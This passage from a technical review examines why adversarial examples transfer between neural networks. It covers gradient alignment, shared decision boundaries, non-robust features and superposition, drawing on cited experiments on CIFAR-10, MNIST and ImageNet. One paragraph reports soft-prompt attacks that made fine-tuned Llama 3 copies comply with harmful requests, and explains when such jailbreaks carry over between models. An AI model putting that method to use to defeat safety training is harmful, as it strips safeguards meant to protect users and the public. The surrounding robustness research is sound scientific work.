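Sharing training data makes the errors overlap. If the two samples have a fraction q of their images in common, e₁·e₂ is about q times dσ²/n, and

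cosine ≈ (|w|² + q·dσ²/n) ÷ (|w|² + dσ²/n)

With |w|² and dσ²/n both equal to 1, the cosine is 0.5 if the samples are disjoint, 0.75 if they are half-shared, and 1 if they are identical. If the samples are disjoint and the source has half as many images, the cosine falls from 0.5 to about 0.41. Bortsova and colleagues saw both effects on retina images, but halving the source's data cut the damage by nearly two-thirds, much more than expected from this example.

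The common part w depends on the training method as well as on the data. For instance, strong regularisation changes what a classifier would learn even from unlimited images. A high cosine therefore shows that two classifiers share a weakness, but not whether the data or the method produced it.

### From linear classifiers to networks

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks behave much like a linear classifier trained on the same data. They reasoned that this classifier generalises, so it learns nearly the same weights from different subsets of the data, and the networks' adversarial examples therefore stay nearly the same too. When they gradually lengthened an FGSM perturbation of one digit, the network's scores for the ten classes changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of lengths. On this view, a perturbation only has to point partly along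 the loss gradient and be long enough to fool a network.

Their comparison of shared wrong labels fits this view. When a linear classifier also misclassified an adversarial example made on the deep network, it gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which is confident only near learned reference points. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linear behaviour does not explain every shared mistake.

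In another experiment, they trained twelve MNIST networks that differed only in seed and combined them into an ensemble. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, the ensemble's error was 91.1% on adversarial examples computed on the whole ensemble and 87.9% on those computed on one member. Most examples computed on one network therefore fooled the ensemble, although that network was part of the ensemble and the budget was large.

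Demontis and colleagues, in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turn the linear idea into a formula for any classifier with a gradient. Let g_F and g_G be the loss gradients of the source F and target G at the clean image. For a small perturbation δ,

target's loss at x + δ ≈ target's loss at x + δ·g_G

An attack with a Euclidean budget ε moves along the source's gradient, so δ = ε·g_F/|g_F|. It raises the target's loss by

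ε·|g_G|·cos(g_F, g_G)

An attack computed on the network itself raises it by ε·|g_G|. Dividing the first increase by the second leaves the cosine, the gradient alignment of the two networks. This is the same ratio as in the linear example, but it can now vary from image to image.

In this formula, the size of the target's gradient determines how much damage any well-directed attack can do, and gradient alignment determines how much of that damage the source's attack achieves. Demontis and colleagues add the variability of the source's loss, meaning how much the loss at an attacked input changes when the source trains on a different sample. A source with an irregular loss surface can have a nearby peak that exists only because of its particular training data, and an attack that climbs that peak does not raise the target's loss.

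They tested all three in their experiment on handwritten eights and nines. For each of five learning methods, including a small neural network with two hidden layers, they trained one strongly and one weakly regularised version. The weakly regularised versions had larger gradients and made more errors under attacks crafted against them. This link between gradient size and vulnerability holds only within a single method. A weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the classifiers but was not the most vulnerable.

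Demontis and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred better between models whose gradients were more closely aligned. They measured alignment as the cosine similarity between the source's and target's gradients, averaged over clean test images. They measured transfer as the target's error on examples made against the source, divided by its error on examples made against the target itself, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 1. The correlation was statistically significant. Better-aligned pairs also produced more similar perturbations. Examples transferred less well from sources whose loss varied more between training samples. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors that use 5,000 binary features, where the attack could add up to 30 features.

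Random forests were an exception on the digits, because even small perturbations from most sources fooled them. One tree decided between eight and nine based on whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that slightly alters almost every pixel is likely to cross many such thresholds, whatever its direction. In the malware test, where the attack altered only a few features, the forests were much more robust. Crossing many thresholds may also be why so many of Katzir and Elovici's examples fooled random forests.

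The first-order formula implies that a transferred attack can never do more damage than one computed on the target itself, but the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues made more errors under an attack computed on its copy than under one computed on itself. The gradient changes over longer distances, and following the gradient of a source with a smoother loss can sometimes produce a more damaging perturbation than following the target's own gradient.

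A network's gradient also depends on its seed, which the linear derivation leaves out. One can treat the seed as adding a further independent error of squared length u. Writing a for dσ²/n, the expected cosines become

seed-only pair: (|w|² + a) ÷ (|w|² + a + u)

disjoint-data pair: |w|² ÷ (|w|² + a + u)

This is only a rough guide, because the effects of data and seed may not be additive in a deep network. The extra *a* in the first numerator is the effect of sharing a training sample.

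The seed's influence does not seem to come from input gradients that persist from the starting weights. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) compared networks' input gradients before and after training on four image datasets and found no correlation. The trained gradients were also at least ten times as large. Starting weights can still matter indirectly by leading training to a different solution, as Kwok and colleagues found when they changed a single weight at the start.

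### How many attack directions do two networks share?

The loss gradient is the most effective direction of attack, but other directions partly aligned with it can also work. The more of these a network has, the more likely it is to share some with another network. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions fool a network at one image.

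Their method uses a limit on how many perpendicular directions can align with the gradient. Suppose a direction works only if its cosine with the gradient is at least α. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so k directions can all work only if kα² ≤ 1. The maximum is therefore 1/α², rounded down, or the number of pixels if that is smaller. Rotating the directions so that they all have the same cosine with the gradient always achieves this maximum.

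The number of perpendicular directions that fool a linear classifier grows with the perturbation budget. If the budget is three times the length of the shortest perturbation that fools the classifier, a direction succeeds when its cosine with that perturbation is at least one third, and up to nine perpendicular directions can succeed. If the budget is five times that length, up to 25 can.

Tramèr and colleagues tested two pairs of MNIST networks with a Euclidean perturbation budget of 5. The networks in each pair had different architectures. The fully connected target had more layers than its source, and the two convolutional networks had different layer designs.

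| | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fooled the source, average per image | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fooled the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Share of directions that transferred | 56% | 15% |
| Transfer rate when the attack used only one direction | 94% | 69% |
| Success of random mixtures of the directions, on the source | 99% | 80% |
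| Success of random mixtures of the directions, on the target | 89% | 63% |

The fully connected networks shared many perpendicular adversarial directions, but the convolutional networks shared few, even though 69% of single-direction attacks transferred between them. In the linear picture, the likely reason is that each direction in a large set is only weakly aligned with the source's gradient. The cosine is about 0.15 for each of 44 directions that share the gradient equally. Such a direction can easily lose its small effect when the target's gradient points somewhat differently, while the gradient direction keeps more of its effect.

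The results also depended on the search method. Tramèr and colleagues tried an attack that searches only the region around an image where a network's output is exactly linear. On the fully connected source, it found an average of 2.58 perpendicular directions, of which 0.45 transferred, and for 70% of images none transferred. This attack can find smaller perturbations than a gradient step, so its failures resemble those of minimum-distance attacks.

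A budget of 5 is very large for MNIST. Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 that are 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance, so the budget is more than enough to turn some real digits into others. The counts show that the shared region is broad at that distance, but they would probably be much lower for perturbations that leave a digit unmistakable. Neither pair consisted of retrained copies, so the counts also don't show how many directions two networks of the same architecture would share if trained with different seeds.

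### How far apart are two networks' boundaries?

Tramèr and colleagues also measured distances to the decision boundary directly. They moved in a straight line from each MNIST test image until one classifier's label changed, then did the same for a second classifier along the same line. The difference between the two distances is the gap between the boundaries in that direction. They measured this gap towards an adversarial example computed on the first classifier, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random image.

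For two fully connected networks, the first network's boundary lay an average of 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries averaged 0.32. An attack that just reaches the first boundary would typically need to be about a fifth longer to reach the second. If both networks were linear and equally hard to fool, the cosine between their gradients would be at least about 0.84. The two distances add up to 1.96, well below both the attack's limit of 5 and the distance between the closest 4 and 9, so this result does not depend on perturbations large enough to change the digit.

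The two networks appear to have had the same architecture, but Tramèr and colleagues do not specify whether their seeds, their data or both differed. The small gap is good evidence that separately trained networks can have similar decision boundaries, but it cannot be attributed specifically to a difference in seeds or in data.

The classifiers' boundaries were also close to each other in harmless directions, which point toward the nearest image of another class. In these directions, a logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away from the starting image, and the gaps between it and the other classifiers' boundaries were less than 1. Boundaries were farthest from the starting image in random directions, which fits the weak effect of noise. The gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when the attacks were computed on a support vector machine. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this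 exception to their implementation, which trained a separate classifier for each digit.

When the second network had adversarial training, the gap between the boundaries in the adversarial direction grew from 0.32 to 0.63, but an attack of length about 2.27 could still cross both. This result comes from an early form of adversarial training and does not hold for all later forms. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from an ordinarily trained copy had almost no effect on the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Boundaries also need not always be close. Tramèr and colleagues give a theorem on when transfer must occur, but they also construct a dataset on which attacks fail to transfer between two kinds of classifier.

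### Decision regions across seeds

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues compared the regions of image space that two networks assign to each class. They chose three CIFAR-10 training images at random and took the plane through them. Each point on the plane is a blend of the three images or lies slightly beyond them. Both networks classified 2,500 points on the plane. The reproducibility score is the fraction of points that the two networks labeled the same, averaged over 500 such planes.

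The next table compares networks with the same architecture but different seeds. SGD and Adam are two standard training algorithms. SAM is an addition to such algorithms that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Architecture | Matching labels, Adam | Matching labels, SGD | Matching labels, SGD with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
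| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |

Two ResNet-18s that are each 95.3% accurate can disagree on at most 9.4% of test images. On the planes they disagreed on 16.3% of points, so their agreement on test images overstates how similar they are at points between those images. Training with SAM raised the score for every architecture compared with SGD alone, even where it did not raise accuracy.

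Architecture visibly affected the decision regions. Convolutional networks had similar decision regions, with or without skip connections. Fully connected networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers differed both from the convolutional networks and from each other. Low accuracy may explain some of these differences, but not all of them, because the vision transformer was less accurate than the MLP-Mixer but more reproducible.

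Wider networks were generally more reproducible, with one exception at small widths. Somepalli and colleagues varied the number of filters in a ResNet-18 and gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels. At about a sixth of the standard width, the network was only just large enough to fit most of its training data, and its decision regions broke into many small fragments that changed from seed to seed. Much narrower and much wider networks had more stable regions. Keeping the starting weights fixed and randomising how training sampled the data produced a similar pattern.

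Theory predicts comparable instability in linear models that are just large enough to fit their data. In these models, the error caused by the sample is unusually large compared with the common part in the earlier derivation. The pattern also fits the results of Mądry and colleagues, who found that wide ordinary CIFAR-10 copies were more vulnerable to each other's attacks than narrow ones, although they tested only two widths.

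The reproducibility score does not measure transfer. It is computed on planes that stretch from one photograph to another, while an attack takes a short step in a chosen direction. Two networks could have the same broad decision regions even if their nearest boundaries lie in different directions from an image. They could also disagree over large areas and still be fooled by the same short step. A direct test would measure the cosine between the gradients of two image networks that differ only in seed. Neither Somepalli and colleagues nor Tramèr and colleagues report this measurement.

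### Why attacks on internal activations do not carry over

Two networks can have similar boundaries although their internal workings differ. Gupta and colleagues, in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, demonstrate this with two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first turns an input x into a list of H activations φ(x) and takes a weighted sum, w·φ(x). The second transforms the activations with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its weights to compensate:

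φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw, so that w̃·φ̃(x) = w·φ(x)

Any change to the input has the same effect on both networks, so every attack on the input transfers perfectly. If an attacker instead adds the same perturbation δ to both networks' activations, the first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. These are equal only if Q leaves the component of δ along w unchanged.

If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the strongest activation attack of a given Euclidean length almost never transfers well. Its effect on the second network divided by its effect on the first is the cosine between w and Qw, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/H. With H = 512 activations, the standard deviation is about 0.04, so the attack typically keeps only a few per cent of its strength, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way.

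The proof assumes that the two networks compute the same function, so it doesn't explain why separate training runs learn similar functions. Gupta and colleagues also point out that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

One experiment used ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, which reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a source network give all of them a chosen wrong label. Some perturbations changed the images, and others changed the activations at one of four layers. Both kinds fooled the source network. On the other networks, the image perturbations were about as successful or slightly less so, while the activation perturbations were much less successful.

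Attacks on first-layer activations sometimes transferred to other networks, perhaps because activations have diverged less at that depth. Computing an activation attack on up to seven networks at once did not help it transfer. Allowing larger perturbations strengthened attacks on the source network without improving transfer. The limits on perturbation size ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 in the max norm. If brightness ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit would allow a pixel to change by 64 of the 256 brightness levels, so the success of the image attacks is weak evidence that subtle perturbations transfer. The failure of the activation attacks is more informative because it occurred even with such large perturbations.

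Direct comparisons of neurons support this explanation. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) searched for matching groups of neurons in networks trained with different seeds and found very little similarity in most convolutional layers, and almost none in deep networks. Layers sometimes matched better near the input, where the networks receive the same images, and near the output, where they must produce nearly the same labels.

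How different two networks look inside depends on the measure. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared networks trained with different seeds. By PWCCA, a common measure, one network's seventh layer was closer to every other layer of the same network than to the other network's seventh layer. By CKA, another measure, the corresponding layers were more alike. CKA compares which inputs resemble each other inside each network, so rotating all the activations leaves its result unchanged. Two networks can therefore score as similar on CKA and still respond quite differently to an activation attack, which depends on exact directions in activation space.

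In one test on language models, the directions did match. Gupta and colleagues trained one Llama 3 model further on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, giving 13 models in all. They then computed soft prompts, lists of artificial word vectors placed before a request, that made a model comply with harmful requests. These attacks consistently transferred between the 13 models, whose activations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. They mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, where the cosine similarity was below 0.05, even though CKA was as high as 0.99 for some of those pairs.

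## Is the shared weakness a pattern in the data?

The shared weakness is partly a pattern in the data. A network trained only on mislabelled adversarial examples can still learn to classify ordinary images, which is possible only if the perturbations contain patterns that predict the labels. Separately trained networks can all learn these patterns, which would explain why attacks transfer. But some weaknesses are specific to a single trained model. An attacker can build perturbations that make one network give a chosen wrong label almost every time, while a retrained copy gives that label less than 2% of the time.

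### The argument from non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks exploit real regularities in images that people don't notice. Their argument has four steps:

1. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses any pattern that helps it predict the label, whether or not a person would recognise the pattern.
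2. Image collections contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.
3. Networks come to rely on these patterns, and an attack succeeds by reversing them.
4. The patterns belong to the distribution that the images come from, so networks trained on different samples of it tend to learn similar ones.

If all four claims hold, a perturbation that reverses such a pattern for one network will often fool another. Few would dispute that ordinary training rewards only accuracy. The other three claims need evidence and a definition of the patterns.

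Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Let E stand for the average over images and their labels. Then

f is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

f is robustly useful if E[minimum of y · f(x + δ) over all permitted δ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

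A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero, but its average in the second condition is negative. The feature tends to indicate the right class on ordinary images, but an attacker allowed to change each image slightly can make it indicate the wrong class on average. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) calls the average in the second condition the feature's robust usefulness.

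For a linear feature, one can calculate this directly. If f(x) = w·x + b and E[y · f(x)] = ρ, the worst perturbation of Euclidean length ε lowers y · f(x) by ε|w|, so

robust usefulness = ρ − ε|w|

Because f has a variance of 1, |w| equals 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the images along the direction of w. The feature is therefore non-robust when ε is larger than ρσ. With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, a feature along a direction with σ = 5 has a robust usefulness of 0.4, while one with σ = 0.2 has a robust usefulness of −2. Both features predict the label equally well on ordinary images, so ordinary training favors neither.

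### Training on mislabelled adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether brittle patterns exist in real images by building a training set in which only such patterns could help. Waseda and colleagues later adapted the method to pairs of networks. Ilyas and colleagues began with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training image, they chose a label t and ran 100 steps of targeted PGD to make the network output t. The Euclidean budget was 0.5, which allows a typical change of about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value. They then labelled the perturbed image t, so almost the whole training set would look mislabelled to a person. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

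They chose t in two ways. In the random scheme, t could be any class, so an image's visible content was unrelated to its label. In the shifted scheme, they labeled every image as the next class in a fixed order. A network that learned from visible content would therefore label every test image as the next class and always be wrong.

They also ran the test with a perturbation budget of 3 on a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

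| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ordinary nine-class ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes that were grouped into the nine broad ones are dogs. If the test images have the same proportions, a network that always predicted "dog" would be about 58% accurate.

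The shifted scheme is the stronger evidence. The new CIFAR-10 network could have fitted its training set well by learning the visible content and linking it to the next class. Ilyas and colleagues checked for this by shifting the test labels too, and the network scored 16.2% on the shifted labels and 43.7% on the true ones. It had relied more on the perturbations than on what a person would see. When they computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, with 5.8% on true labels and 65.5% on shifted ones. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's prediction, so they add little that predicts the new label.

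A pattern that helps on test images cannot be peculiar to the training images. The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected separately by other researchers, with 55% accuracy after random labelling and 44% after shifted labelling. This supports the fourth step of the argument, since a network trained on a disjoint sample could have learned the same patterns. It also agrees with the medical experiments of Bortsova and colleagues, in which attacks kept much of their effect when the source and target networks had no training images in common.

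Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether learning from the shifted set is linked to transfer. They trained five architectures on that set and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained the same architectures in the ordinary way and attacked them with adversarial examples from the original ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from the shifted set were also fooled more often, as the argument predicts, and targeted attacks gave a similar result. But five architectures are a small sample, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 in some other respect might also score high on both measures.

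In another experiment, they changed the data and kept ordinary training. For each CIFAR-10 image, they used image inversion to alter an unrelated image until it closely matched the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The resulting images mostly kept that network's features. An ordinary network trained on them reached 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% under attack at a budget of 0.5, compared with 0.0% under attack for one trained on the original images. Changing the data alone therefore made an ordinarily trained network less vulnerable. The gain was smaller under a harsher test. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, against networks trained on such images, at a max-norm budget of 4/255. They report 12.4% accuracy in one case.

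### What else could the new networks have learned?

The visible content can still influence the random scheme. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain this using a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is robust because a perturbation can change it by only 0.1, which is too little to reverse it. Choosing labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label. But an attack towards "cat" raises the feature by up to 0.1 and an attack towards "dog" lowers it, which creates a weak correlation that a new network can learn and apply to ordinary images.

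Goh measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019). With random labelling, accuracy was 88%, and robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of it. The shifted scheme avoids the problem because its robust features are strongly tied to the original class and the perturbation is too small to change that. Whatever a network learns from them therefore lowers its accuracy on the true labels.

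Another objection is that, under the definition, the sum of a useful, robust feature and a useless, brittle term can count as a useful, non-robust feature, even though only the robust part predicts anything. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but answer that such features could not have produced the result of the shifted scheme. The attack would reverse only the brittle term and leave the robust feature tied to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary images.

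Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, proposes instead that the new network learns from the old network's mistakes. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, and it still classified ordinary test images well. On this view, the relabelling experiment is one case of a wider effect, in which a network's errors carry information about what it has learned. Engstrom and colleagues consider this a restatement of their own explanation. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass as a frog, and a second network trained on that label can learn the same association. The association works on new images only if green backgrounds do help to identify frogs.

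The experiments therefore give good evidence that ordinary attacks add or remove patterns that predict labels. They don't show that every part of a perturbation does this, or that a perturbation has to do it to succeed.

### Adversarial examples built not to transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that exploit weaknesses of one network and almost nothing that its copies share. The source F was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Ten more ResNet-18s, F₁ to F₁₀, were trained on the same collection from different starting weights. For an image x with true label y and a chosen wrong label t, the attack searches for an x′ that minimises

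L(F, x′, t) + average over i of L(Fᵢ, x′, y), keeping x′ within the budget

The loss on F favours perturbations that make F produce the wrong label, while the average over the ten copies favours perturbations that leave the copies' answers correct. Nakkiran then tested the resulting adversarial examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack.

| Attack | Budget | Source gives the chosen label | New copy gives the chosen label |
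|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 8/255, max norm | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Built not to transfer | 8/255, max norm | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD | 2.5, Euclidean | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Built not to transfer | 2.5, Euclidean | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Ordinary PGD's targeted transfer rates between networks that differ only in seed are high for such a strict test. In the other two rows, the source network still gave the chosen label about 99% of the time, so a weak attack doesn't explain the low transfer rates. Nearly every image therefore has some adversarial examples close to it that transfer and others that don't, and an attacker who simply follows the source's gradient tends to find one that partly transfers.

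The linear calculation for two classifiers with weights w + e₁ and w + e₂ suggests why this works. Ordinary attacks move an image against both the common part w and the source's own error e₁. Averaging ten copies mostly cancels their separate errors and leaves something close to w. An attack that must not disturb this average has to rely on moving the image against e₁, which has almost no effect on a new copy because the errors of separate networks are nearly perpendicular. Deep networks are not linear, but as the calculation predicts, changes that did not affect the ten copies did not affect an eleventh either.

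Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment with the shifted scheme. The table gives the newly trained network's accuracy on ordinary test images, scored first against their true labels and then against labels shifted to the next class.

| Perturbations in the training set | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, max norm | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Built not to transfer, max norm | 2.5% | 75.9% |
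| Ordinary PGD, Euclidean | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Built not to transfer, Euclidean | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on the non-transferring examples learned to associate their visible content with the shifted labels. It learned nothing useful from the perturbations about the classes they targeted. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights.

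The experiment shows that the perturbations lack usable evidence for the wrong class, but it doesn't rule out useful features of another kind. The attack favors any change that makes the ten copies more confident in the true label, so it could strengthen brittle patterns of the original class. In the shifted training set, such patterns would make the wrong association easier to learn, which would help explain the scores above 70%.

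The results for ordinary PGD also qualify the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that the new network relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content. In Nakkiran's max-norm test, the network relied more on the visible content, by 40.4% to 23.7%. An accuracy of 23.7% on true labels still requires useful patterns in the perturbations, because a network that used only visible content would score close to zero. How strongly a network relies on these patterns evidently depends on the attack and the training recipe.

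Nakkiran's other example is a task whose data contain no brittle patterns. Every image is all white or all black, with pixel values of +1 or −1 plus random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, wrong labels included, changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of only 0.01. The weakness came from fitting the wrong labels, since stopping after a single pass through the data gave a robust network.

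This example shows why a "bug" need not be peculiar to one seed. Two networks that fit the same wrongly labelled images might well develop some of the same weaknesses, and attacks could then transfer between them even though the distribution contains no brittle pattern. Networks trained on different samples would be less likely to share these weaknesses. Nakkiran did not test transfer on this task, but a similar effect could partly explain why sharing training images usually increases transfer.

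### The original authors' response

Engstrom and colleagues agree that both kinds of adversarial example exist, as Ilyas and colleagues had said in a footnote. In their response, the group denies ever claiming that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that fixing the flaws of individual models, for example by reducing overfitting, would not eliminate adversarial examples. Networks would still rely on brittle patterns that help them classify ordinary images, and attackers could still reverse those patterns.

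They also deny that the data are the only cause. A dataset can contain a useful but brittle pattern that only some architectures can learn. Two networks with the same architecture would then share a weakness that a network with a different architecture lacks, even if all three were trained on the same images.

Ilyas and colleagues count Nakkiran's experiment as support for their explanation of transfer. They added his non-transferring examples to their comparison of the five architectures. A new network learned little from these examples, and the examples hardly transferred, so the new point fell on the same trend. This is only partly an independent test, because a network trained on the relabelled images is itself a separately trained network, and Nakkiran's attack suppresses whatever such networks respond to. One would therefore expect learning and transfer to fall together. The experiment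 does show that an attack can remain just as effective on its source network when its examples hardly transfer.

### Patterns that help only one kind of learning

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features are useful beyond supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled images. Ilyas and colleagues had tested them only in that setting. Even a meaningless mark can predict a label there, for example if someone stamps the same small symbol on every training image of a class. Li and colleagues reason that a real feature of images should help a network whatever task it trains on.

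They therefore tried three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar activations for two altered versions of the same image. Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. After each kind of training, they froze the network's weights and used labels to train a linear classifier on its activations.

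For the training images, they used the method that had produced the robust set of Ilyas and colleagues. Matching the activations of an adversarially trained network gave images with mostly robust features, and matching those of an ordinary network gave images with mostly non-robust ones. Their score compares each set with unaltered images under the same learning method:

relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the altered set ÷ accuracy after training on ordinary images

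On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four learning methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The difference was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised learning, 0.141 with a diffusion model and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Robust features scored between 0.775 and 0.880 with the same methods.

Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3), but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even between a supervised and a contrastive ResNet-50. Li and colleagues conclude that the learning method affects transfer much more than the architecture does, and that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one learning method.

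The scores don't refute the relabelling experiment. Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern useful if it correlates with the label, and it can do so even if a network trained without labels never picks it up. Such a network might miss faint patterns because contrastive learning changes the colours and crops of its images, which may destroy them. A network trained to fill in or clean up pictures reduces its error most by getting the clearly visible content right. The scores do show that the images alone don't determine which patterns a network will use. Two copies that differ only in seed have the same learning method, so they should still pick up many of the same patterns.

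*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many brittle patterns are small parts of features that people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. These parts predict the class well, but they are small enough for an attack to alter.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

A more recent explanation starts with how a network stores information. Here a feature is a concept, such as "has wheels", that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with d activations has room for only d perpendicular directions, but networks often represent more concepts than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. For instance, the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 activations, and the network computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from them.

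Let feature i have the direction vᵢ, of length 1, and the strength aᵢ in a given image. The layer's activations are then h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and the network reads feature j as

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is interference from other features, and it is usually small because most features are absent from any one image. But an attacker can slightly activate many features chosen so that their effects add up. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each to a strength of 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as much as if feature j were fully present.

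*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an artificial task. Each input has one group of numbers per class, and the correct label is the class whose group has the largest sum. A small linear network must compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then recover the label. Because the rule is known, the experimenters could recompute the correct label after an attack and count only perturbations that left it unchanged.

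If the matrix W compresses the input and w_c is the direction from which the network reads class c, the most effective perturbation for moving an input from class s towards class t is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. The attack also required compression. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With only two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight.

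By the same formula, attacks should transfer when the angles between features are the same in both networks. Rotation preserves these angles, so if the second network has the same arrangement of features but rotated, as in the example of Gupta and colleagues, its best perturbation is identical.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar these angles were by changing the data. They made the inputs of different classes active independently, in pairs, or in a ring where each class tended to be active with its neighbours. For each kind of data, they compared 45 pairs of networks trained with different seeds.

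| Inputs of different classes | Similarity of the angles (six classes, two dimensions) | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Linked in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

When inputs are independent, many arrangements of features work equally well, and networks trained with different seeds learn different ones. Networks learn nearly the same arrangement whatever the seed if the inputs are linked in a ring, because training keeps features that often occur together from interfering.

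In this account, the weakness exists because the model has too few dimensions, and the data determine how much of it two copies share. Networks trained on independent inputs were still open to attack, but nearly every perturbation that fooled a network trained from one seed failed on those trained from other seeds.

The toy task does not fully separate this account from that of Ilyas and colleagues. In the ring, activity in one class makes its neighbours more likely, so a perturbation that raises a neighbour's inputs also adds a little real statistical evidence for the class itself. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) combine the two accounts by suggesting that the relabelling experiment succeeds because perturbations activate interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

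Evidence from real images is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output, using five seeds for each width and four image collections. The overlaps between class directions were similar from seed to seed, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, lay closer together. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps also predicted how an attack would affect the scores of the other classes when the layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but they predicted this poorly when it had ten, one for each class (0.16).

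Yet widening the layer hardly made these networks more robust. Under PGD attacks with a budget of 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. If crowding in this layer were the main cause of the weakness, extra dimensions should have helped much more, as they did in the toy task. Crowding in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the experiment did not vary crowding there.

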